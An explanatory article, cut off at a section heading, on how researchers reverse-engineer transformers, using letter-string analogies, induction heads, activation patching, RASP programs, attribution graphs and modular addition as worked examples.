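# Reverse-engineering how a transformer solves analogies, and what this shows about learned abstraction

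## What is an analogy task, and what parts of a transformer could solve one?

In an analogy task, the solver sees a relation between some items, or a change made to them, and must reproduce it with other items. Psychologists have long used such tasks to study human reasoning. Researchers now also give them to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and then examine the network's internals to find out how it arrived at its answers. This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared it to a programmer trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

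Hofstadter and Gabora (1989), in *Synopsis of the Workshop on Humor and Cognition*, ask how one can change ijk "the same way" if abc changes to abd. Most people answer ijl, because they see the change as "replace the last letter by its successor". But ijd also fits, if the change was "replace the last letter by d", and even abd fits, if the change was "replace the whole string by abd". Logic alone doesn't exclude these literal readings, but people rarely think of them, so "correct" here means something like "the answer most people find natural".

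A transformer could produce the same answer, ijl, in three ways. It may have met this problem, or a close variant, in its training data and be reproducing what followed. It may rely on a shortcut, a solution that fits the training data through some surface regularity and fails when that regularity goes away. For example, if every training problem moves the last letter up by one, a network can score perfectly without using the worked example. Or it may work out what changed between abc and abd and apply that change to ijk.

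*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) describes a shortcut of this kind in RAVEN, a set of 70,000 visual puzzles in which the solver picks the missing panel of a grid from eight candidates. The designers made each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the right one, so the most common shape, size and fill among the candidates identify the answer. Another team trained a network on the candidates without the grid, and it reached about 90% accuracy, compared with about 84% for college students who saw the whole puzzle.

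### Four families of task

The abc problem is a letter-string analogy. Douglas Hofstadter devised the domain in the 1980s, and he and Melanie Mitchell wrote a program, Copycat, to solve problems in it. The problems look trivial until the change from abc to abd can't be applied directly to the target string. In ppqqrrss, a pair of letters has to play the part that a single letter played in abc. The string srqp runs backwards, so "successor" may have to become "predecessor". In xyz, the last letter has no successor, and the Copycat domain deliberately forbids wrapping round to a. Hofstadter and Gabora report that most people, once they have seen the options, like wyz best. This answer mirrors the original change because abc is at the start of the alphabet and xyz is at the end, so the first letter moves back one place instead of the last letter moving forward.

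Copycat solved letter-string analogies with a network of concepts, a workspace, and many small agents that built and destroyed groupings there, at first almost at random and then more deterministically as a coherent reading emerged. As Mitchell notes, its makers put the concepts in by hand. They also wrote its procedure, which anyone can read in the code, whereas a transformer learns its procedure in training. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, later built a systematic set of letter-string problems, combining transformations such as "extend the sequence", "remove the repeated letter" and "sort" with complications such as longer targets or a switch from letters to numbers. Other researchers have since permuted the alphabet, so that the solver must work out which letter comes next in the new order.

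Word analogies have the form "Paris is to France as Berlin is to ?". To answer this one, the solver must already know that Berlin is the capital of Germany, which the prompt does not include. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, point out that the best-known English test sets consist largely of grammatical pairs such as member:members::fact:facts, which need no such knowledge. Given try:trying and the invented verb "zoop", anyone can answer "zooping" without knowing what it means. So a single accuracy figure on word analogies can mix recalling facts with applying a spelling rule, and an explanation of how a network does one may not apply to the other.

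A third family of tasks uses only patterns of sameness and difference. After "mot lek mot", which follows the pattern ABA, the sequence "fid ral" should continue with "fid". After "mot lek lek", which follows ABB, it should continue with "ral". The tokens are arbitrary, so only each token's role matters, meaning its place in the pattern (A or B). *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* (2024) describes a two-layer transformer that parses such strings into templates, AAB into ααβ and ABB into αββ. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines ABA and ABB rules and letter strings in the same language models, which makes it possible to ask whether the two families share any mechanisms.

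The last family concerns correspondences between two sets of facts. In the classic example, the sun is to the solar system as the nucleus is to the atom. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a version in which the solver maps the sun to the proton, and they build an artificial version of the task. They create two groups of made-up entities with the same web of relations inside each group, then train a transformer on short facts of the form "entity, relation, entity". The training data also includes some cross-group pairs, each written as three tokens: an entity, a special symbol f, and the entity's counterpart in the other group. The test is to name the counterpart of an entity whose pair was absent from training. The big difference from letter strings is that the prompt contains no worked example of the change, so whatever the network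 uses to find the answer must already be in its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted.

### Relations over surface features

The standard account in cognitive science of what makes something an analogy is structure-mapping theory, which Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). Gentner separates attributes, which belong to one object ("x is large"), from relations, which hold between two or more ("x collides with y"). When we draw an analogy, we discard attributes and try to preserve relations, favouring those that belong to a connected system, for instance because one causes another. In the comparison of atom and solar system, "revolves around" carries over and "yellow" does not. "More massive than" also carries over, but "hotter than" doesn't, because mass is part of the connected system of force and motion and temperature isn't. In Gentner's arithmetic example, 3:6::2:4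 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) still defines analogy as sameness of a system of relations, whether or not the elements are alike. The main complaint, which Mitchell presses, is that the computer models that grew out of the theory start from descriptions that someone has already divided into objects, attributes and relations, whereas real situations aren't already divided this way. "Bridge", for example, could be an object, a property of the Golden Gate, or a relation between two shores. Copycat builds the description and finds the mapping at the same time.

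This complaint has some force for a transformer, since its input is a row of tokens with no relations marked. If the transformer does map relations, it must first build them from the tokens, and a researcher who claims to have found a relation inside the network has to say which internal quantity represents it. The theory still provides a usable test. If the items are replaced while the relations stay the same, the answer should change to match the new items.

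### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives its input as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in small models, single letters. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding. The original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), used embeddings of 512 numbers. It added a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position, because nothing else in the architecture represents their order.

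From there on, each position has a running vector, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads information from it, and what one layer adds stays available to later ones unless something removes it.

Layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query of one position, compared with the key of another, determines how much information flows between them, and the value is the information that flows. If the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and each key has d_k numbers, then

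$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of positions. Dividing the scores by √d_k keeps them from growing so large that learning stalls. Softmax then turns each position's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. A layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original transformer), each with its own matrices. One set of weights determines where a head takes information from and another determines what it passes on, which is a large part of why researchers can analyse heads.

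Feed-forward layers are the other component. They transform the vector at each position on its own:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at a position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Only attention moves information between positions, so to solve "abc to abd, pqr to ?", a transformer must use attention heads to bring information about c, d and r to the position where it produces the last letter of the answer. It must also encode that s follows r, in the layout of the embeddings or in the weights of the later layers.

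The 2017 transformer had an encoder, which processed the whole input and let every position attend to every other, and a decoder, which then produced the output one token at a time while attending to the encoder's result. Most current language models keep only the decoder, in which a mask stops each position from attending to anything after it. In these models, unlike in an encoder, the vector at the c of abc cannot contain information about the d that comes later, so the model has to compare the two letters at the d or later.

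### The induction head, a small algorithm in full

The induction head is the simplest well-understood algorithm that researchers have recovered from a transformer. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, then when A appears again, the induction head predicts B. For example, given the sequence "blue 7 tree 4 blue", it makes "7" more likely as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the previous position and copies information about the token there. The residual stream at "7" then records that the preceding token was "blue". In the second layer, the induction head at the final "blue" forms a query that matches "blue". Its keys come from the records of preceding tokens, so the best match is the position of "7", not the earlier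 "blue". The head attends there and raises the score of "7" in the output.

This mechanism uses a key shifted by one token. It takes two attention layers, because one layer must write a record of the previous token before a later layer can use it. Models with a single attention layer can't do this, so they rely on crude associations between particular tokens. For example, if one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it also has to raise the probability of "keep … in bay".

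The account is convincing because the weights have the matching and copying structure it requires, and because the heads still attended to the right places when Elhage and colleagues fed the model random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English couldn't help. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, stress that the rule holds regardless of what A and B are. The rule is therefore not a memorised table, and in that narrow sense a two-layer network already has something like a variable.

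Olsson and colleagues proposed that looser versions of induction heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text in the prompt to improve its later predictions. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for the claim that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later removed heads from 12 language models and found that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, rather than induction heads. The output of a function-vector head encodes which task the examples demonstrate. Many of these heads start out as induction heads during training.

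Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Olsson and colleagues compared how well models predict the 500th token of a text and the 50th, which differs from measuring performance on a task with a few examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports both measures for three models. Removing function-vector heads harms performance on few-example tasks more than removing induction heads does, while the reverse is true for predicting later tokens.

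Exact copying can't solve the letter-string problem "abc → abd, ijk →". An induction head at the second arrow would attend to the a that followed the first arrow and so start to answer abd, which is so literal that hardly any human offers it. To get ijl, a network needs a mechanism that applies the same change to different letters.

### Behaviour, algorithm, implementation

It helps to distinguish a network's behaviour (which answers it gives, right and wrong) from its algorithm (the steps that lead to those answers) and its implementation (the heads, layers and vectors that carry out the steps). This distinction is adapted from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose top level is the problem and its ideal solution, which a real system's behaviour may fall short of. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's version to language models. For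 the induction head, the behaviour is completing repeated sequences, the algorithm is "find the earlier A, take what followed it", and the implementation is a previous-token head in one layer that feeds the keys of a head in the next.

A model's behaviour can hint at its algorithm. Ku and colleagues recount that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29, which is hard to explain if it simply counts. Correct answers are much less informative. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count to detect duplicates. They built each procedure into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks scored at least 96%, so the scores could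 not be used to tell which networks sorted and which counted. Their internal representations did differ. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, pairs of sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting procedure averaged 0.01.

Those procedures were put in by design, so the experiment only shows that different algorithms can produce equal scores. But such differences also arise in training. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that similar networks trained on the same arithmetic task learned different algorithms, depending on details such as their width. Elhage and colleagues also note that where position information is available in the residual stream, a model can reproduce the induction head's behaviour by arithmetic on positions, in effect by locating the earlier A and moving one place along.

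How different two algorithms are also depends on how much detail we use to describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the circuits that looked so different in the arithmetic networks share a single, more abstract solution. Letter-string problems can also be solved in several ways. One network might apply "last letter plus one" to every problem, another might compute the step from c to d and add it to k, and a third might store each letter paired with its successor. All three would answer ijl, so telling them apart requires testing inputs chosen to separate them or examining the networks' internals.

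## How is an algorithm recovered from a trained transformer?

Researchers usually work through the steps below to find out which procedure a network follows. The example is a simplified letter-string problem, "c → d, k →", whose expected answer is l.

1. Choose a task with a known answer rule. The researcher can then generate and score any number of problems, and knows which intermediate results to look for.
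2. Form candidate algorithms, such as "always add one" and "add the step from c to d", and find inputs on which they disagree. On "c → e, k →", the first gives l and the second gives m.
3. Locate the heads, layers and token positions on which the answer depends.
4. Read what the vectors there represent, for example the letter k or the size of the step.
5. Intervene on those vectors and check that the output changes as the candidate algorithm predicts.
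6. Write the algorithm down precisely enough for someone else to run it.
7. Predict new behaviour from it, such as errors on a kind of input that nobody has tried yet.

In practice, researchers repeat this process several times. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe a cycle of decomposition, description and validation. If validation fails, the researcher goes back and revises the components or the hypothesis.

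The network also has to be good at the task, or there is no algorithm to find. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The model correctly completed 92% of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is "Mary", but it got almost no additions of one- and two-digit numbers right.

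### Tools for reading activations

An attention map is a grid that shows how much each position takes from every other position in a given head. Suppose the map for "c → d, k →" shows the final arrow attending strongly to d. The head may be fetching the letter d, or it may be fetching information about c that an earlier head copied to d's position, as happens in an induction head. Sawant and Krejčí point out that attention shows where information may flow, but not always what the information is or whether the prediction depends on it.

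A probe tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. The researcher stores the activations for many prompts and trains a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict a property from them, such as whether the step is one letter or two. If the classifier succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain that property in an easily readable form. The network may still not use it, because the residual stream carries a lot of information that later layers ignore. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present, since the network can encode it in a more complicated way that the probe misses.

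Principal component analysis doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the activations along the first two directions reduces each vector of hundreds of numbers to a point on a two-dimensional plot. If the embeddings of the 26 letters lie along a curve in alphabetical order, "next letter" could be a short move along the curve. But the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that matter, and the plot would miss a rule that the network encodes along a direction with little variation.

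Representational similarity analysis compares patterns of similarity among activations. For 100 prompts, the researcher calculates how similar the activations are for each of the 4,950 pairs, then correlates these numbers with the similarities that a hypothesis predicts, such as 1 for two prompts with the same rule and 0 otherwise. Because the method compares only similarities, it also works between layers or between networks of different sizes. A high correlation can be misleading when a simpler explanation predicts similar values. If prompts with the same rule also tend to share letters, the letters alone can produce a high correlation, so the researcher should check whether shared letters predict the similarities just as well.

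The logit lens takes the matrix that converts the final residual stream into token scores and applies it to the residual stream at an earlier layer. If k has the top score after layer 3 and l has it after layer 5, layers 4 and 5 probably apply the step from k to l. However, an early layer may hold information in a form that the output matrix can't translate. It may also write something that a later attention head uses to decide where to attend, and the lens doesn't capture such indirect effects. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) introduces a variant that accounts for them.

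### Tools for changing activations

All the tools so far are correlational. To find out whether the network uses what they reveal, researchers have to change something.

The bluntest method is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and checks what the network can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. With either replacement, the result doesn't show which part of the task the component handles. A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" has to represent that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component that handles any of these can spoil the answer.

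Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because some models have backup heads that take over when the usual head is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the measured loss was only about 30% of the head's real contribution.

Patching, also called causal mediation analysis, replaces an activation with one from a run on another prompt. The choice of prompt determines what the experiment tests, because whatever the two prompts have in common stays the same. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while copying them from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that process the language.

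In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the model's activations. One way to get this vector is to average the activations over many two-step prompts and subtract the average over many one-step prompts. If adding it to the activation on a new one-step prompt changes the answer from l to m, this direction can control the step. But a large enough vector can alter the output through a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs, so a small one that keeps the activations within their normal range gives better evidence. Checking that m in particular becomes more likely also helps rule out the possibility that the added vector simply disrupted the computation.

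### A patching experiment in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The clean prompt is "c → d, k →", with answer l, and the corrupted prompt is "c → e, k →", with answer m. To measure which answer the network favours, take the logit difference, meaning the score of l minus the score of m before the softmax. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs:

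- On the clean prompt, the researcher stores the activations. The logit difference is 4.0.
- On the corrupted prompt, it is −2.0, so the network now prefers m.
- On the corrupted prompt again, the researcher replaces one head's output at the final arrow with the output stored from the clean run. The difference is now 2.5.

The share of the clean behaviour that the patch recovers is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{2.5+2.0}{4.0+2.0}=0.75$$

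A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. So this head's output carries much of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

The prompts differ in their rule, one step versus two, but both have an arrow at the patched position. Using the same token is essential because the stored vector at the position of d and e would also encode which letter is there. In the extreme case, patching the embedding at that position would turn the corrupted prompt back into the clean one, so recovery would be guaranteed. The prompts are identical except for d and e, so any difference between their vectors at the final arrow must have come from the worked example through attention.

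This result doesn't show whether the head carries the rule or the finished answer, since "move one step" and "output l" would both restore l. A second patch can distinguish the two by putting the head's stored activation from "c → d, r →", whose answer is s, into the run on "c → e, k →". The network should then output l if the activation carries the rule, or s if it carries the answer. Studies of ABA and ABB patterns use the same idea by swapping the internal representation of an item's role.

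Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can raise the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's score without raising the right one's, so they recommend checking the individual scores as well. If a patch disrupted the computation so badly that l and m ended up with equal scores, the difference would be 0 and the "share recovered" would be 2/6, or 0.33, even though the patch had recovered nothing.

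Patching also cannot detect a head that carries only information the two prompts share. An algorithm that computes the step from c to d needs the letter c, but c is in both prompts, so a head that brings only c to the final position would score 0. Finding that head requires another corrupted prompt that changes c, such as "b → d, k →".

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary. Suppose the corrupted prompt is "g → i, k →". One head carries the first letter of the example, and another carries the second. Restoring only the second letter gives the step from g to d, three letters back, so the answer becomes h. Restoring either head alone doesn't recover the clean answer, l, but corrupting either one in the clean run destroys it.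 If the two heads instead carried the same information, restoring one would be enough, and corrupting one would have little effect.

The method of corrupting the prompt also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing a word with a similar one and adding random noise to its embedding. When they looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as replacement did. In the Mary-and-John task, noise also made one head look harmful, although earlier work had found it helpful. They suspect that noise puts the network in states it never reaches on real text, and they recommend replacement. With either method, they found only one of the three main heads that copy the right name into the answer when they patched one head at a time and measured the logit difference. Such a sweep is a starting point, and finding the rest takes manual inspection and path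 patching, which changes the signal one component sends to another without changing the first component's other effects.

### Writing the algorithm as a program

Once the parts are known, plain English is often too imprecise to describe what they do together. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. `select` compares pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, like an attention pattern. `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions, as an attention head does. Elementwise operations work on each position separately, like feed-forward layers.

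In RASP, "add the step from c to d" looks roughly like this, if letters stand for their numbers in the alphabet and positions count from 0:

```
first  = aggregate(select(indices, 0, ==), tokens)
second = aggregate(select(indices, 2, ==), tokens)
query  = aggregate(select(indices, 4, ==), tokens)
answer = query + (second - first)
```

For "c → d, k →" the program fetches 3, 4 and 11 and returns 12, which is l. The three fetches don't depend on each other, so three heads in a single layer could do them, and the feed-forward layer after them could do the arithmetic. The program also gives the researcher predictions to test. A network that runs it should answer j to "c → b, k →". It should fail on a permuted alphabet, because the letters' numbers are fixed, and when an extra word at the start moves the rest of the prompt along by one position, because it finds letters by position alone.

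A program that solves a task may differ from what a network learns. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens are equally frequent. It reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns like those of their program, but they had also trained it to reproduce those patterns. When they compared programs with trained transformers on other tasks, the similarity varied. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the attention matched only in part for reversing a string.

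RASP can also be used to test the tools themselves. With an ordinary network, nobody knows the right answer, so a wrong explanation can go unnoticed. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that converts RASP programs into transformer weights. It turns each elementwise operation into a feed-forward block and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, arranges these in layers so that every step comes after the ones it needs, and fills in the weight matrices. For a program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and the last holds the fraction. A researcher can apply a probe or a patching method to this network and check the result against the program.

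Such networks are far tidier than real ones because they keep every variable in a separate place. A benchmark called InterpBench therefore retrains them to make their weights look more natural while keeping the circuit the same. This retraining often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the procedure to 30 further programs and obtained eight usable networks. Another 21 retrained networks no longer reproduced their program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile.

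Huang and colleagues extract a program from a transformer's trained weights. They first rewrite a small transformer as an equivalent program, which can be enormous because it has a variable for every path through the layers. They then delete whatever has little causal effect and, where they can, replace learned matrices with simple operations such as "same token" or "previous position". One four-layer network, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, became a program of 16,201,616 lines. They cut it to three lines, which count the characters and output the most frequent one. For copying a string without repeated tokens, the method recovered the two steps of the induction head, although no one had specified them in advance.

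Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the short program matched the network's answer on at least 90% of inputs. For the algorithmic tasks, networks were trained on strings of under 50 tokens and tested on strings of up to 150. Extraction succeeded for all eight tasks on which the networks handled the longer strings, and for none of the three on which they didn't. On a second set of tasks, drawn from formal languages, it succeeded for only nine of the 14 networks that handled longer strings. The method needs a network whose normalisation steps can be replaced by a linear operation, and Huang and colleagues have only applied it to small models trained on one task each.

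### Automated search and attribution graphs

A large model has too many components to patch by hand, so automated circuit discovery scores the connections between heads and layers and keeps the ones that matter for a task. Some methods use gradients to estimate what each patch would do without running it. Others learn switches that cut as many connections as possible while preserving the output. Mueller and colleagues found that these two approaches locate circuits best. Both still depend on a person's choice of prompts, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes constructing well-matched clean and corrupted pairs as the main practical bottleneck for gradient-based methods.

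Once the connections in a circuit are known, researchers still have to explain what its components do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language model agents could do this, using 84 InterpBench circuits with known explanations. The agents inspected a component, proposed a role for it, and wrote code to test the proposal. Of the four models tested, the best at classifying components chose the right role from five categories for 79% of them, and the best at naming the overall task was right 83% of the time. Stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses, and made more of their mistakes when testing them, through incomplete plans or code that didn't run.

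Individual neurons are also hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder replaces a feed-forward layer and is trained to give the same output using units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often say what a feature responds to. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which a feature can also write to all later layers. With these replacements in place, an 18-layer language model kept the same top prediction for about half of a varied set of prompts.

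To study a single prompt, they add back the error that the substitutes make, so that the output matches exactly, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The effect of one feature on another is then linear. If feature s has activation a_s, and w_{s→t} is the weight of its connection to feature t, then its contribution to t is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the input tokens through the features to the output. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues then test the graph by changing features in the original model, and the effects mostly agree with it.

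When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each supporting that word's initial letter. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph can't show because it is built with attention held fixed. This is a serious gap for analogies, which require matching an item to its counterpart, because attention patterns might do this matching. The OpenMOSS team has since built graphs that include attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, offers them for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

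A more basic difficulty is that each graph describes one prompt. In a joint review by five organisations in 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y. The features in a graph can also split a regular structure into separate pieces. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but transcoders applied to the same task produce what looks like a lookup table, so someone who relied on the graph alone could mistake a rule for memorisation.

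Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* had a similar result when it tested the method on GPT-2 Small's completion of "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that favour years after the start year in the prompt. Some of the transcoder features instead favoured late years whatever the start year, and one contributed only for start years between 6 and 14. It also isn't clear that using features is always worth the extra work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of the published case studies with ordinary neurons and got comparable results.

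### A complete example: finding a path through a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, applied nearly the whole workflow to a small transformer. The network receives the edges of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, the root, and a goal node at the end of one branch, and it must output the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one attention head each, and after training on 150,000 trees it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

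Even the first output is hard, because the right branch at the root depends on where each branch leads. One candidate algorithm starts at the root and searches downwards, so it has to follow several branches. Another starts at the goal and works upwards, which is simpler because every node has only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a later theoretical study, considers a version in which the transformer writes out the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it. The network of Brinkmann and colleagues had to trace this path internally before it produced the first step.

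They found that it does climb. For every edge from A to B, the first layer copies information about A to the position of B. A probe for the complete edge at that position scored 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it, where 1 is perfect. The probe reached only 0.19 at the position of A, which comes earlier and so can't receive information about B. The first layer also copies the goal to the final position. Each later head finds the edge that leads to the current node and fetches that node's parent. This resembles an induction head, except that it retrieves what came before the match instead of after.

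If this is right, the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal, and its output should depend on nothing else about the tree. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing each head's output with the one it produced on a different tree that had the same node at the corresponding height. The network performed nearly as well as before on paths of up to five edges, the most that five climbing layers can cover.

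The algorithm described so far should fail on longer paths, but the network usually succeeded. On these paths, the same replacement made the network confidently wrong, and the heads in the last two layers were responsible. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time and stores the partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as commas. The last layers join these partial paths to the path from the goal. Patching the storage positions with activations from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little at five, and a large effect beyond that. The stored paths did not fully explain the network's behavior. The last two heads also raise the scores of the current node's children unless they are dead ends, which gives the network a reasonable guess when the climbing falls short.

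The recovered algorithm is a general procedure with a fixed depth, plus a way to extend that depth and a heuristic for the remaining cases. It covers fewer cases than the network's accuracy figure, because the network trained on shuffled edge lists but Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only lists that run from the ends of the branches up to the root. For other orders, they found preliminary evidence of similar mechanisms, with the partial paths stored in different places.

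## What evidence shows that a model uses the proposed algorithm?

A recovered algorithm is a hypothesis about a network. It may give the right answers by steps that the network doesn't take, or it may describe one part of the network correctly but miss the part that contributes most to the network's answers. Different kinds of evidence help detect different mistakes.

| Evidence | What it rules out |
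|---|---|
| The algorithm gives the same outputs as the network, including the same wrong answers | Procedures that solve the task but fail on different inputs |
| Its intermediate values match quantities in the network's activations | Procedures that reach the same outputs by other steps |
| Changing those quantities changes the output as the algorithm predicts | Quantities that the activations contain but the network doesn't use |
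| The algorithm covers the whole computation, from input to output | Accounts that leave the real work to a part nobody examined |
| It correctly forecasts results that nobody had when they proposed it | Descriptions fitted to known results |
| It holds for networks trained from other random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights | Accidents of one training run |

If networks trained from other random seeds don't use the algorithm, it may still be the right account of the original network, but the finding is less general.

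### Modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Several teams have reverse-engineered networks trained on this task and disagree about what they found, so the task is a good case for comparing kinds of evidence.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means taking two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputting the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The transformer soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

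Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies the term when test accuracy first exceeds 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network turns addition into rotation. The embedding places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two angles with the standard identities

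$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, the output matrices give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. With k = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998, which are too close to tell apart reliably. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

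The intermediate values match this account well. Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the feed-forward activations, two for each frequency, that should carry the sines and cosines of the summed angle. The predicted sine or cosine explained 93% to 98% of the variation along each direction. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

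They then replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, which had no effect on accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores substantially hurt performance, while keeping only those five reduced the network's loss (its average penalty for putting too little probability on the right answer) by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the activations, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

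They also used the account to follow the network through training. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the loss on both training and test pairs stayed flat. But removing the five frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs, so the network was gradually switching from memorised answers to the trigonometric procedure. Test performance jumped only after that, while weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, was removing the rest of the memorised solution. The same network therefore had a perfect training score both when it relied on memorisation and later when it used the general procedure.

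A network can also contain the right structure and still give wrong answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines networks made only of feed-forward layers and trained on modular addition with so many false labels that they didn't generalise and had an accuracy of 0.40%. Their weights still contained waves whose phases, or offsets, were related as addition requires, and idealised networks built from those phases reached 95.8%. Someone who looked only at the weights might have wrongly concluded that the original networks could do modular addition.

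### Clock or pizza

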